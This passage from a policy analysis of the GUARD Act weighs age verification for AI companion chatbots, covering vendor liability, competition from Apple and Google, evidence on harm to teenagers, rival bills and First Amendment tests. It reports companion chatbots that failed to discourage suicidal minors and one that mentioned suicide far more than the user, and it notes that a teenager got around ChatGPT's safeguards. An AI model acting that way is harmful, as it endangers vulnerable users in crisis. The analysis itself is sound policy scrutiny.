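The trade association wants Congress to provide one. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Privacy, Security, and First Amendment Concerns Regarding Proposed Age Verification Mandates* (2026) is a letter of 3 March to the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that later received the House bill. It does not discuss the GUARD Act, but its proposals are a useful comparison:

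| The association's proposal | Reported text |
| --- | --- |
| Set a required outcome and leave the technology open | Largely adopted, through "reasonable certainty" |
| Minimise data | Adopted |
| Keep the company that checks age separate from the service | Allowed, not required |
| Independent testing, audit and certification | Absent |
| Hold platforms accountable | Adopted |
| Safe harbour for services that follow recognised standards in good faith | Absent |

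The letter also repeats the industry's argument that an age check does not have to leave a record of anyone's identity, and says the association's members have completed more than a billion checks.

A safe harbour tied to certificates would benefit these members. Providers would have a legal reason to choose certified vendors, and small rivals would have to pay for an audit before they could compete. The proposal would still solve a problem for providers, who currently cannot find out in advance whether an error rate is acceptable.

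### How contracts could share the risk

The provider stays liable under the bill when its vendor makes a mistake, so the two companies would have to divide the risk by contract. The obvious way is an indemnity, in which the vendor promises to cover the provider's losses, but no sensible vendor would offer an unlimited one at the assumed prices. At those prices, a vendor earns about 18 cents for each adult who starts the process, so it would need fees from about 1.4 million adults to cover one maximum penalty of $250,000, even if it had no other costs.

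Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to roughly a year's fees. Such a limit would cover about three maximum penalties for the companion service with five million accounts in the earlier cost example, but just over 1% of one maximum penalty for the developer with 20,000 users, who pays its vendor $3,477. A small developer would therefore still bear nearly all the risk, even with an excellent vendor.

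A contract could address accuracy more precisely by having the vendor guarantee that its software passes no more than a stated share of 17-year-olds in NIST's test at a given challenge age. The vendor could also agree to pay compensation if an update made the results worse. It would probably refuse to take responsibility for the provider's decisions, such as setting the challenge age at 20 to avoid annoying young adults.

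Providers would also want the right to inspect what a vendor keeps. Song said many of Persona's partners already ask about its retention policies and request audits of how it keeps and redacts data. Such inspections would matter more under the reported text than under the introduced one, because the reported text's data rules would bind the vendor as well as the provider.

### Competition from Apple and Google

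The reported text lists operating-system and app-store accounts among its examples of verification methods, which gives Apple and Google an advantage that facial-estimation companies lack. If either company has verified a user's age from an ID, a chatbot provider can rely on the user's account instead of paying a vendor. But the bill would not require Apple or Google to check anyone's age, and most of the ages they now hold do not clearly come from an ID.

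In Britain, Apple has turned on age filters by default for iPhone users and requires an age check to change them, according to Biometric Update. If it did the same in the United States and relied on IDs, it could verify many adults before they opened a companion app. In its analysis of the White House paper, Biometric Update predicts that Apple and Google could become gatekeepers of age across the internet, "if they want to".

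Biometric Update reports that Meta's policy director, Helen Charles, argued at a 2025 industry conference for age checks by operating systems or app stores, although Meta was already using Yoti when teenagers tried to change their stated age. Mark Kluepfel, a business owner whom Biometric Update quotes, accuses Meta of lobbying to move its legal risk onto Apple, Google and others. Under the GUARD Act, a verified age from Apple would help Meta show that its process was reasonable, but Meta would still be legally responsible for keeping minors away from its AI characters.

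One of the two main reasons vendors give for expecting to stay in business is that device signals leave gaps, as when a child picks up a parent's unlocked phone. McConvey (2026), in *Loop8 launches device-based age assurance middleware*, reports that Loop8 tries to close this gap by asking for a face or fingerprint before it requests the user's age from Apple or Google. This won't help if the child's fingerprint also unlocks the phone. Loop8 makes money from the same device signals that might displace other vendors.

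Tony Allen of the Age Check Certification Scheme makes the other argument, writing about a free age-verification app that the European Commission is promoting. He accepts that the app turns basic proof of age into a commodity, but says businesses will still pay somebody to connect it to their products, watch for fraud and provide another route for people who can't use it. Burt (2026), in *Digital wallets challenge age check market to change*, likewise reports that wallets are pushing vendors towards systems that combine credentials, estimation and risk-based checks.

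Allen helped write the international standard and works for a body that certifies vendors, so he has a stake in their survival. His argument is still plausible for the United States. A companion provider with a website, an iPhone app and an Android app would receive different signals from each, and none from some users. A small developer would rather pay one company to handle these differences and gaps than build its own system.

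But that is a different business from selling millions of face estimates. Biometric Update's *One check to rule them all* describes private firms' fear that government wallets could make them irrelevant, and a verified age from Apple or Google would pose the same threat. Companies that sell only facial age estimation have the most to lose, because a device signal would replace the quick first check they sell. Persona, Socure and k-ID could add the signal to their existing services and charge for handling the exceptions. Document checkers might even gain Apple and Google as customers, unless those companies verified the IDs themselves.

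If the bill became law soon, vendors would probably do most of the initial checks, because Apple and Google could not verify enough American adults within 180 days. Vendors would be in a weaker position a few years later, when a new user of a companion chatbot might already have a verified age on her phone. A vendor deciding whether to expand for the GUARD Act should count on the initial rush to verify users with frozen accounts, but be wary of forecasts that assume the same demand every year.

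## Whether excluding minors from AI companions would protect them

Age checks cost money, annoy adults and create privacy risks, so they are worth having only if keeping minors away from AI companions makes them safer. The sponsors' argument that it would has five premises:

1. Many minors use AI companions.
2. Companions cause some of them serious harm.
3. Warnings and parental controls don't prevent that harm.
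4. Keeping minors out would prevent it.
5. A provider can't keep minors out without checking every user's age.

Supporters mostly argue for the second premise. Matthew Raine told senators that ChatGPT began as his son's homework helper and became "a confidant and then a suicide coach". NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, lists children's deaths in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* and asks, "How is it that we still allow AI companions in the hands of children?" The American Principles Project, a conservative group, argues that children are impressionable and likely to regard companions as people.

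The third and fourth premises get much less attention, but they matter more to the choice between bills, because most of the rival proposals are also based on the view that chatbots have harmed children.

### How many teenagers use companions

The usual figure, cited in PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), is that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion at least once. It comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025, which described companions as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal. About half of the teenagers used a companion at least a few times a month, and a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support.

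In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center got much lower figures by asking 1,458 teenagers of the same ages about particular products and purposes. Among them, 64% used a chatbot of any kind and 9% used Character.AI, while 16% said they used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Oddly, more teenagers had tried a companion in Common Sense Media's survey than used any chatbot in the other. This is partly because Common Sense Media counted teenagers who tried a companion once and stopped. Some of its respondents probably also counted ordinary conversations with ChatGPT as companion use.

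Pew's 12% best matches the reported text, under which a chatbot can count as a companion because users make emotional disclosures to it. With about 21 million people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, that is roughly 2.5 million teenagers. The first premise is therefore true even on a cautious estimate, although "three in four teenagers" greatly exaggerates how many have anything like a relationship with a chatbot.

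### The deaths and the lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024, alleging that her son Sewell had formed a romantic attachment to one of the app's characters before his death. McQue reports that Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. NCOSE writes that Juliana's conversations with Character.AI bots turned sexual, and that she confided in them about her mental health for weeks. When she told one she was going to write a suicide letter, it did not discourage her, refer her to emergency services or suggest she talk to her parents. Her family's lawyer accuses the company of cutting her off from family and friends "by design, and for market share".

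Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle cases brought by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including Garcia's. The filings did not disclose the terms, and a settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused a death.

The Raine family's case against OpenAI, filed in August 2025, is the most important one for general assistants. Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

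Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot that recommends a helpline 100 times can still do harm in other conversations, and using it can make things worse for a boy who was already at risk.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, three of them by adults aged 23, 26 and 48. PYMNTS also reports that Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging in part that a gunman sought ChatGPT's advice before a deadly shooting at Florida State University. These lawsuits support the claim that chatbots can be dangerous, but they weaken the argument for protecting only people under 18.

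### What a case can show and what a study can show

A chat transcript is strong evidence of how a product behaved. If a bot answered a child's suicide plan with sympathy but no referral, the transcript alone shows that the company's safeguards failed. It can also suggest how the harm happened, such as by the bot encouraging the child to keep secrets from her parents. But it can't show whether the child would have survived if she had never used the chatbot.

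Counting deaths among users doesn't settle this either. About 7 in 100,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year. Among 2.5 million teenagers who confide in chatbots, that rate would mean about 175 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. The number would probably be higher, because unhappy teenagers are more likely to confide in a chatbot.

Studies have the opposite weakness, because they can miss rare but serious harms. Suppose that using companions raised the risk of suicide by a tenth. That would mean about 18 more deaths a year among the 2.5 million teenagers, which most people would consider a very good reason to act. But a study that followed 1,000 of them would expect only one suicide in about 14 years, so it could not detect the difference. Studies can measure loneliness, dependence and mood, but even if they find that the average user is fine, a few users could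 still be in great danger.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports the largest well-known experiment. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

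The study's most quoted finding is that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is weaker evidence than the study's randomized comparisons, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports experiments in which a short conversation with a companion relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. But relief after one conversation is weak evidence about the effect of two years of them, which may not be good for someone even if each conversation brings relief.

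Neither study included minors. A Chinese study, *AI Technology Panic* (Huang et al., 2024), twice surveyed 3,843 adolescents with an average age of 13. The share who were dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24% between surveys. Adolescents who had mental health problems at the start were more likely to become dependent later, but those who started out dependent were not more likely to develop mental health problems. This suggests that dependence on AI is more a result of teenagers' mental health problems than a cause. However, the study covered AI in general, and a companion that professes love may well affect a 13-year-old differently.

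The House has in effect conceded that nobody knows whether excluding minors from AI companions would protect them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *KIDS Act* (2026), a child-safety package, orders the National Institutes of Health to run a four-year study of the benefits and risks of chatbots for minors, including their effects on loneliness, anxiety, social skills and suicidal thoughts. But a child who is 13 when the study begins will be 17 when it ends, so Congress can't reasonably be expected to do nothing until then.

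The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the second premise. Some companion products have responded to children in crisis in ways that no competent adult would, and this probably contributed to some deaths. There is no good evidence that companions harm most of the teenagers who use them.

### Whether warnings and parental controls have failed

Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but some children still became attached to them. People can cry at a film they know is fictional. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine may prevent a misunderstanding, but it won't do much for a child who already knows it's a machine and is attached anyway.

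The evidence that parental controls fail is weaker than the GUARD Act's supporters suggest. Jane Doe's limits on her son's use failed, but they covered time and apps, not what the chatbot wrote. Adam Raine died in April 2025, before OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that September, and Sewell Setzer and Juliana died before Character.AI offered parents reports on their children's activity. The best-known cases therefore can't show that such controls don't work.

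A better reason to doubt parental controls is that few families use them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision on by the end of 2022. The parents who set up controls are also likely to be those who already pay attention. A system that relies on parents gives the least protection to a lonely child whose parents are overstretched, while a legal ban would cover her too.

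Ambrose, who opposes bans and universal age checks, accepts that child suicides show "a clear need" for effective regulation of chatbots. He argues that parental controls suit families better than a single rule because children's needs differ. This is persuasive for decisions such as how long a 16-year-old may practise Spanish with a chatbot, but less so for whether a bot may discuss suicide with a 13-year-old, because hardly any parent would allow that.

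### What minors would lose

Some teenagers may benefit from an AI companion. A shy boy can rehearse a difficult conversation, and a gay teenager in a hostile home can talk about being gay without anyone overhearing. The best-known evidence comes from *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots*, a 2024 paper by Maples and colleagues, which surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

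That finding should be read as cautiously as the lawsuits. The students were adults who had chosen the app and kept using it, and nobody can check what would have happened without it. But a legislator who accepts a parent's account of a death as evidence of harm can't dismiss these 30 accounts entirely.

Supporters can reply that teenagers could still get advice from ordinary chatbots, which the bill would leave available. That is true only if the bill's definition of a companion does not cover general assistants. If they are covered because users confide in them, teenagers would lose access to both, including where the benefits are most plausible.

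The bill also overrules parents. A mother who has read her son's conversations with a companion and thinks they help him could not let them continue. Defenders usually reply that the law does not let parents consent to every danger, and that companies can't easily tell whether a parent consented or a child clicked a button on her mother's phone. This defence would be stronger if companions were known to harm most children who use them, as cigarettes do. Where the evidence is of rare but terrible harm, a law could reasonably let parents opt in to a restricted version.

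A sudden ban could itself distress some children. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many adult users described something like grief. Character.AI phased out its chats for minors over several weeks, but the GUARD Act would freeze unverified companion accounts on a single day. It does not require providers to warn children beforehand, end conversations gradually or refer anyone for help. Congress could add all three requirements without weakening the ban.

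### Where teenagers would go instead

Excluding minors from AI companions protects them only if they don't turn to something worse. The closest evidence comes from state laws that require age checks for pornography. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared internet searches in states with and without such laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%. The data don't include the searchers' ages, and many were surely adults who did not want to show an ID. Even so, the study shows that users can easily move from a company that obeys the law to one that ignores it.

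A teenager might find it easier to leave an AI companion app than Instagram, because she wouldn't be leaving friends behind. But switching companions might be harder than switching pornography sites, because she would lose a character that remembers her. A determined teenager could also run a downloadable model on her own computer, with no account, no safeguards and no company watching for signs of crisis.

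Supporters can fairly answer that few 13-year-olds will do this. Many children use whatever is popular, free and easy to get, so a law that removes the popular apps will reduce use even if it can't end it. Large companies also have reputations and money to lose, so the bill would work best on the services that reach the most children. This makes the fourth premise plausible for young and casual users. It is least plausible for isolated older teenagers, who have the strongest reasons to look for a replacement and are among those the sponsors most want to protect.

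A less obvious danger is that a minor who gets past the age check will get the adult product. If ChatGPT counted as a companion, OpenAI would have to close its teen version to minors. A 16-year-old who borrowed her sister's ID would then use a chatbot that treated her as an adult, with no parental alerts. Barring minors gives providers no reason to build a safer version for those who get in anyway.

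### Rival bills that rely on what the provider knows

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the *CHATBOT Act* (2026) two days before the GUARD Act vote. It would require family accounts for children under 13. A provider would also have to notify a parent and get the parent's consent before a user it knows to be 13 to 17 could open an account. If the parent consented but did not set up a family account, the teenager's settings would stay at their most protective level.

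The provider "knows" a user's age if it has actual knowledge or if the circumstances fairly imply it. If a girl signs up as a 19-year-old, the provider has no duty to question this at first. But if she then asks for help with ninth-grade homework every evening and complains that her mother won't let her go out, a regulator could argue that any sensible person would have realised she was about 14. By its terms, the bill does not require age verification or the collection of new data about age. It also does not require parents to show a government ID to consent.

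Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that such a vague standard would encourage companies to collect more data anyway. It probably would, but the most likely result is software that guesses ages from conversations the provider already has. That software would miss many minors, but it would burden adults less than an ID check.

The CHATBOT Act creates a different privacy problem for teenagers. Its family accounts give parents a full record of their child's conversations and tools to analyse it. This could save a child who has told a chatbot that she plans to kill herself, but it could also expose one who has confided that her father hits her. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill imposes a "one-size-fits-all mandate". The GUARD Act is open to the same criticism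 because it stops parents from allowing their children to use AI companions, whereas the CHATBOT Act obliges parents to get involved.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the CHATBOT Act on 5 August 2026. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* quotes Cruz as saying the bill would also make companies try to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and tell parents with linked accounts. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists NCOSE and the American Principles Project among the bill's supporters. Both groups also back the GUARD Act, so they evidently see the two bills as complementary. But if both became law and ChatGPT counted as a companion, minors would be barred from it, leaving little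 for the family accounts to govern.

The committee also approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, sponsored by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can remember what they say. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026) uses the same knowledge test as the CHATBOT Act and defines a minor as anyone under 18. The bill would also limit manipulative design, but the committee removed individuals' right to sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy group that endorsed the bill.

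The useful and harmful effects of a chatbot's memory are hard to separate. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer memory because it helps with tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Both are right, because a chatbot that can store a child's verb mistakes can also store what upsets her.

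The House's KIDS Act would do the least. Its chatbot rules apply only when a provider knows, or should have known, that a user is under 17, so they leave out 17-year-olds. The chatbot must tell these users that it is an AI, give them a crisis hotline if they bring up suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. It may not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. Companies must have policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs, but could still offer companions to children.

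Another part of the KIDS Act does require age checks, for sites where more than a third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors. It covers only images and other visual material, so a companion app that sent a 14-year-old nothing but explicit text would not have to check her age under that part.

### Rival bills that check everyone

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Senators John Curtis (R-Utah) and Adam Schiff (D-California), would instead require providers to treat every chatbot user as a child until they had verified that the user was an adult. Providers would have to use age-estimation technology, but could accept an age signal from an operating system or app store unless they had information that contradicted it. If two signals disagreed, the younger age would count.

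Because this bill covers general chatbots, more adults would face an age check than under the reported text of the GUARD Act. But an error would matter much less. A 22-year-old misclassified as 17 would get a chatbot with the children's safeguards, as would an actual 17-year-old, whereas the GUARD Act would leave both without an AI companion. The safeguards include limits on sexual content, on claims to be sentient and on attempts to make a child emotionally dependent. Unlike the GUARD Act, the bill also bans using age-estimation data for any other purpose.

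Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed another bill in July, the CHAT Act 2.0. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that it would require age verification, parental controls and usage limits, with separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. It would bar companion chatbots from having romantic or emotionally manipulative conversations with minors. An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* (2025), would have required everyone who used a companion chatbot to create an account and have their age checked.

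The White House's March 2026 framework would accept a parent's statement of a child's age. It also endorses parental controls and protections against sexual and self-harm content.

### State laws and the position in Congress

States have moved faster. PYMNTS cites a count of 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and related uses of AI, introduced in 49 states and the District of Columbia since 2025. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer suicidal users to help. When operators know a user is a minor, they have further duties, such as filtering sexual content and reminding the user every three hours to take a break. Lisa Callan, who sponsored a similar law in Washington State, HB 2225, said national rules would be better but "we can't wait".

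The California law will become stronger in January 2027, when phones and computers there must start passing users' age brackets to apps. A separate state law treats a provider whose app receives this signal as knowing the user's age range, so the provider will find it hard to claim it didn't know a user was a minor. Children can still lie about their age, but parents often set up a young child's phone.

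The table compares these proposals' requirements about age. Its entries for the CHATBOT Act and the SAFE KIDS Act describe the bills as introduced.

| Proposal | What someone must show | When the duties to minors begin | Are adults checked? | Last known step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUARD Act, reported text | Every companion user must prove adulthood | Not applicable, since minors are barred | Yes | On the Senate calendar, May 2026 |
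| CHATBOT Act | A parent must consent for a minor | When the provider knows, or circumstances imply, that the user is under 18 | No, except consenting parents | Committee approved it, 5 August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Nothing | Same test of knowledge | Not required | Committee approved it, 5 August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | An age estimate or device signal must indicate adulthood | At once, for every unverified user | Yes | Referred to committee, June 2026 |
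| CHAT Act 2.0 | Users must verify their age | Once the user is identified as a minor | Probably | Introduced, July 2026 |
| KIDS Act, chatbot rules | Nothing | When the provider knows or should know that the user is under 17 | No | House passed it, 29 June 2026 |
| White House framework | A parent's statement could be enough | For Congress to decide | For Congress to decide | Recommendation, March 2026 |
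| California SB 243 | Nothing | When the operator knows that the user is a minor | No | In force since January 2026 |

None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, but *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, called its prospects of clearing both chambers dim. Blumenthal, the GUARD Act's lead Democrat, dismissed the package as a "pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. He objected to the House's removal of a duty of care, which would oblige platforms to prevent foreseeable harm, not to any lack of age checks for chatbots. Liu reports that Cruz wants to pass the committee's bills on the Senate floor while negotiating with the House.

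### Safeguards that apply to everyone

A chatbot should not encourage anyone to commit suicide, so a law could forbid it for users of every age, and providers would not need to know who was a child. A law could also require crisis referrals and reminders to take a break, and ban chatbots from urging users to hide things from their families, without requiring age checks. Such rules would have covered the adults in the lawsuits against OpenAI as well as Adam Raine. The GUARD Act's offence of encouraging suicide also covered adults until the committee amended it.

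OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people, most of whom must have been adults.

Universal safeguards sometimes fail, which is their main weakness. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its protections could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind that attached users have. In a test it published that October, an updated model responded as the company wanted in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Newer models may do better, but a parent could reasonably refuse to accept a 9% failure rate in such conversations. Age checks also fail, and a child who gets past one still needs the safeguards.

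Some protections can't apply to everyone. Adults may want a romantic companion, and a law that banned chatbots from flirting with adults in order to protect minors would be hard to justify. A provider also can't notify a user's parents without knowing that the user is a child and who the parents are. These are the strongest reasons to establish age, and they support the fifth premise for romantic and sexual companions, but not for a general assistant that listens to someone describe a bad day.

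A provider could give everyone a version with strict crisis rules and no romance or professions of love, and ask for proof of age only from adults who wanted fewer restrictions. Most users would never face a check, and a child who lied about her age would gain nothing. The GUARD Act would bar minors even from this restricted version, because under its definition emotional disclosures alone can make a chatbot a companion. Congress could remove that test and keep the ones about affection and personas. The drawback is that a boy in Adam Raine's position could still confide in ChatGPT, and his safety would depend on how well it answered him.

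## Whether the First Amendment allows the requirement

If Congress passed the GUARD Act, somebody would almost certainly sue to stop the age checks before they took effect. The most likely challenger is NetChoice, which has fought many state laws on children and social media and argues that this bill violates the First Amendment too. The amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but many laws that affect speech are still valid. To decide whether a law is valid, a judge first chooses which legal test to apply, and that choice often determines the outcome.

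### Three levels of scrutiny

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas set out the three tests.

| Test | When courts use it | What makes a law valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech because of its content | It is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law ignores content, or burdens protected speech only as a side effect | It advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary |
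| Rational-basis review | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity | Any conceivable set of facts gives it a rational basis |

Two cases about online pornography show how much the test matters. In 2004 the Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law and found it probably unconstitutional, because the government hadn't shown that filters installed by parents would be less effective at protecting children. In *Paxton* the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks. Filters might have worked as well or better, but intermediate scrutiny did not require Texas to choose the least restrictive method.

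Challengers to the GUARD Act would want strict scrutiny. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Talking to a chatbot is protected speech, or gives users access to it.
2. An age check burdens adults who want that speech.
3. Whether the bill requires a check depends on what the chatbot says.
4. Strict scrutiny therefore applies.
5. Less restrictive ways to protect children exist, so the bill fails.

Minors have a separate complaint, because the bill would bar them from companions altogether.

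### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The best-known ruling on the first premise came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, refused to dismiss claims including product liability and wrongful death. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects.

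Garcia replied that words are speech only if a human intends to communicate something. Her lawyers relied on an old case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners had claimed free-speech rights on his behalf. The court said that "Blackie can clearly speak for himself" and saw no need for his owners to claim those rights for him, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

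Conway wrote that "at this stage" she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. This left the question open, although some headlines treated it as a ruling that chatbots have no protection. According to a news report published by the Free Speech Center, she also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

That second finding helps challengers more than the first helps the government. The GUARD Act would restrict people's access to chatbots, and the Supreme Court has long protected access even when the speaker has no rights. In 1965 it struck down a law that required Americans to return a card to the Post Office before receiving communist propaganda from abroad. The people who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments that sent it did not.

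FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and it does not bind other judges. No appeals court appears to have decided since then whether chatbot output is speech.

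The developer's own rights are harder to assess. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would still be true if a company left those choices to AI. A developer who trains a character to be kind and witty makes creative decisions, but doesn't choose each sentence. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that Conway was wrong to doubt that such output is speech.

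On the other side, *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, argues that chatbots get much weaker protection than social media because they answer individual users and are not "modern public squares". It also questions whether a chatbot is like a library or bookstore. But the First Amendment also protects private conversations and solitary reading. Users also write half of the conversation, and FIRE argues that choosing words for a prompt is itself protected communication. Users' rights will probably be enough to support the first premise, whatever courts decide about the software.

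### How heavily an age check burdens adults

Both sides in *Paxton* accepted that proving one's age burdens an adult's access to speech, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the website might sell visitors' information or lose it to hackers, and that this risk would deter people from visiting. An appeals court that upheld an Ohio social media law in June 2026 called the burden of age checks "marginal", according to Reason's *6th Circuit backs ban on Ohio minors using social media* (2026).

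The Texas law is a useful comparison because the Supreme Court has already accepted the burden it puts on adults. The reported text of the GUARD Act is less burdensome in some ways. Texas requires an ID or transaction records, whereas the GUARD Act would probably let most adults pass with an age estimate based on their face. But the GUARD Act would require users to open an account and prove their age again later, which Texas does not. Texas also forbids websites to keep the identifying information. The GUARD Act has no such ban, and recent leaks of ID documents give adults a reason to worry. A companion app also holds a record of what its users confided, which many would find more embarrassing than a list of videos they had watched.

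The second premise is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that strict scrutiny applies. That depends on what the bill regulates.

### Content or conduct

A law is content-based if it singles out speech for its subject or message. Under the GUARD Act as reported in the U.S. Senate, a chatbot can count as a companion by "suggesting affection" or by presenting itself as a fictional character. For example, two apps could use the same model, with one telling a user that her code has an error and the other telling her that it missed her. Only the second may need an age check, because of what it said.

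Defenders can reasonably reply that the bill treats a companion the same way whatever opinions it expresses about politics, God or football. The age check applies to products that simulate a relationship, which defenders could call a design choice, like a feed that never ends. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that a rule about signs was not content-based merely because an official had to read a sign to apply it. In January 2025 it applied intermediate scrutiny to the law forcing a sale of TikTok, and upheld it, because Congress was worried about China's access to data and not about what people posted.

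Supporters can point out that the Supreme Court has often called protecting children's physical and psychological well-being a compelling interest. The committee exempted most search and coding tools and added several ways for users to prove their age. If a judge accepted that the bill regulates conduct, these changes would give it a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny.

But an endless feed works the same way whether the posts are about cooking or war, while a chatbot shows affection mainly by writing affectionate words. In a 2010 case about aid to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because the conduct consisted of communicating a message. The bill's findings also weaken the defence. One is that companions spread "harmful or sexually explicit content", which is a concern about what they say.

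The committee's amendment reduced the bill's burden on speech but gave challengers a better argument for strict scrutiny. The introduced text required age checks for all chatbots, regardless of the content they produced, so the government could have argued that the rule was content-neutral. The reported text covers far fewer products, but defines them largely by the content of their output.

### Why the Texas law survived

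The Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. A site that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors access the material as a result. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks 6–3.

Since 1968 the Court has allowed states to keep children from seeing material that is obscene for minors, although adults have a right to it. Such material appeals to minors' sexual interest, depicts sexual conduct in a way that is patently offensive for them, and has no serious value for them. Thomas reasoned that the power to keep it from children includes the ordinary means of doing so, such as requiring proof of age. Sellers of alcohol and tobacco ask for proof of age, and shops that sell pornography usually have to. He concluded that no one, adult or child,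 has a right to see this material without proving their age. The check burdens adults only as a side effect of keeping the material from children, who have no right to it, so intermediate scrutiny applied.

Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the Texas law directly restricted speech that adults have a right to see, and did so because of its content. She would have applied strict scrutiny, though she believed the law might well have survived it.

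Most conversations with companions are not obscene, even by the standard for minors. A 16-year-old has no right to a pornographic website, but she has a right to read a story in which a character consoles a lonely girl, and probably to chat with such a character. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that obscenity is so far the only category in which the Court has let legislatures draw different lines for adults and minors based on content. *Paxton* would directly support age checks for companions that sell erotic role-play, but it gives much less support to checks for companions that make everyday conversation.

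The Congressional Research Service also describes a broader reading, under which intermediate scrutiny applies whenever a law aims at unprotected speech and burdens protected speech only incidentally. To rely on this reading, the government would have to identify unprotected speech in the output of AI companions, such as fraud or soliciting a crime. Some companions may produce such speech, but the bill would also bar minors from companions that do not.

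### The video-game case

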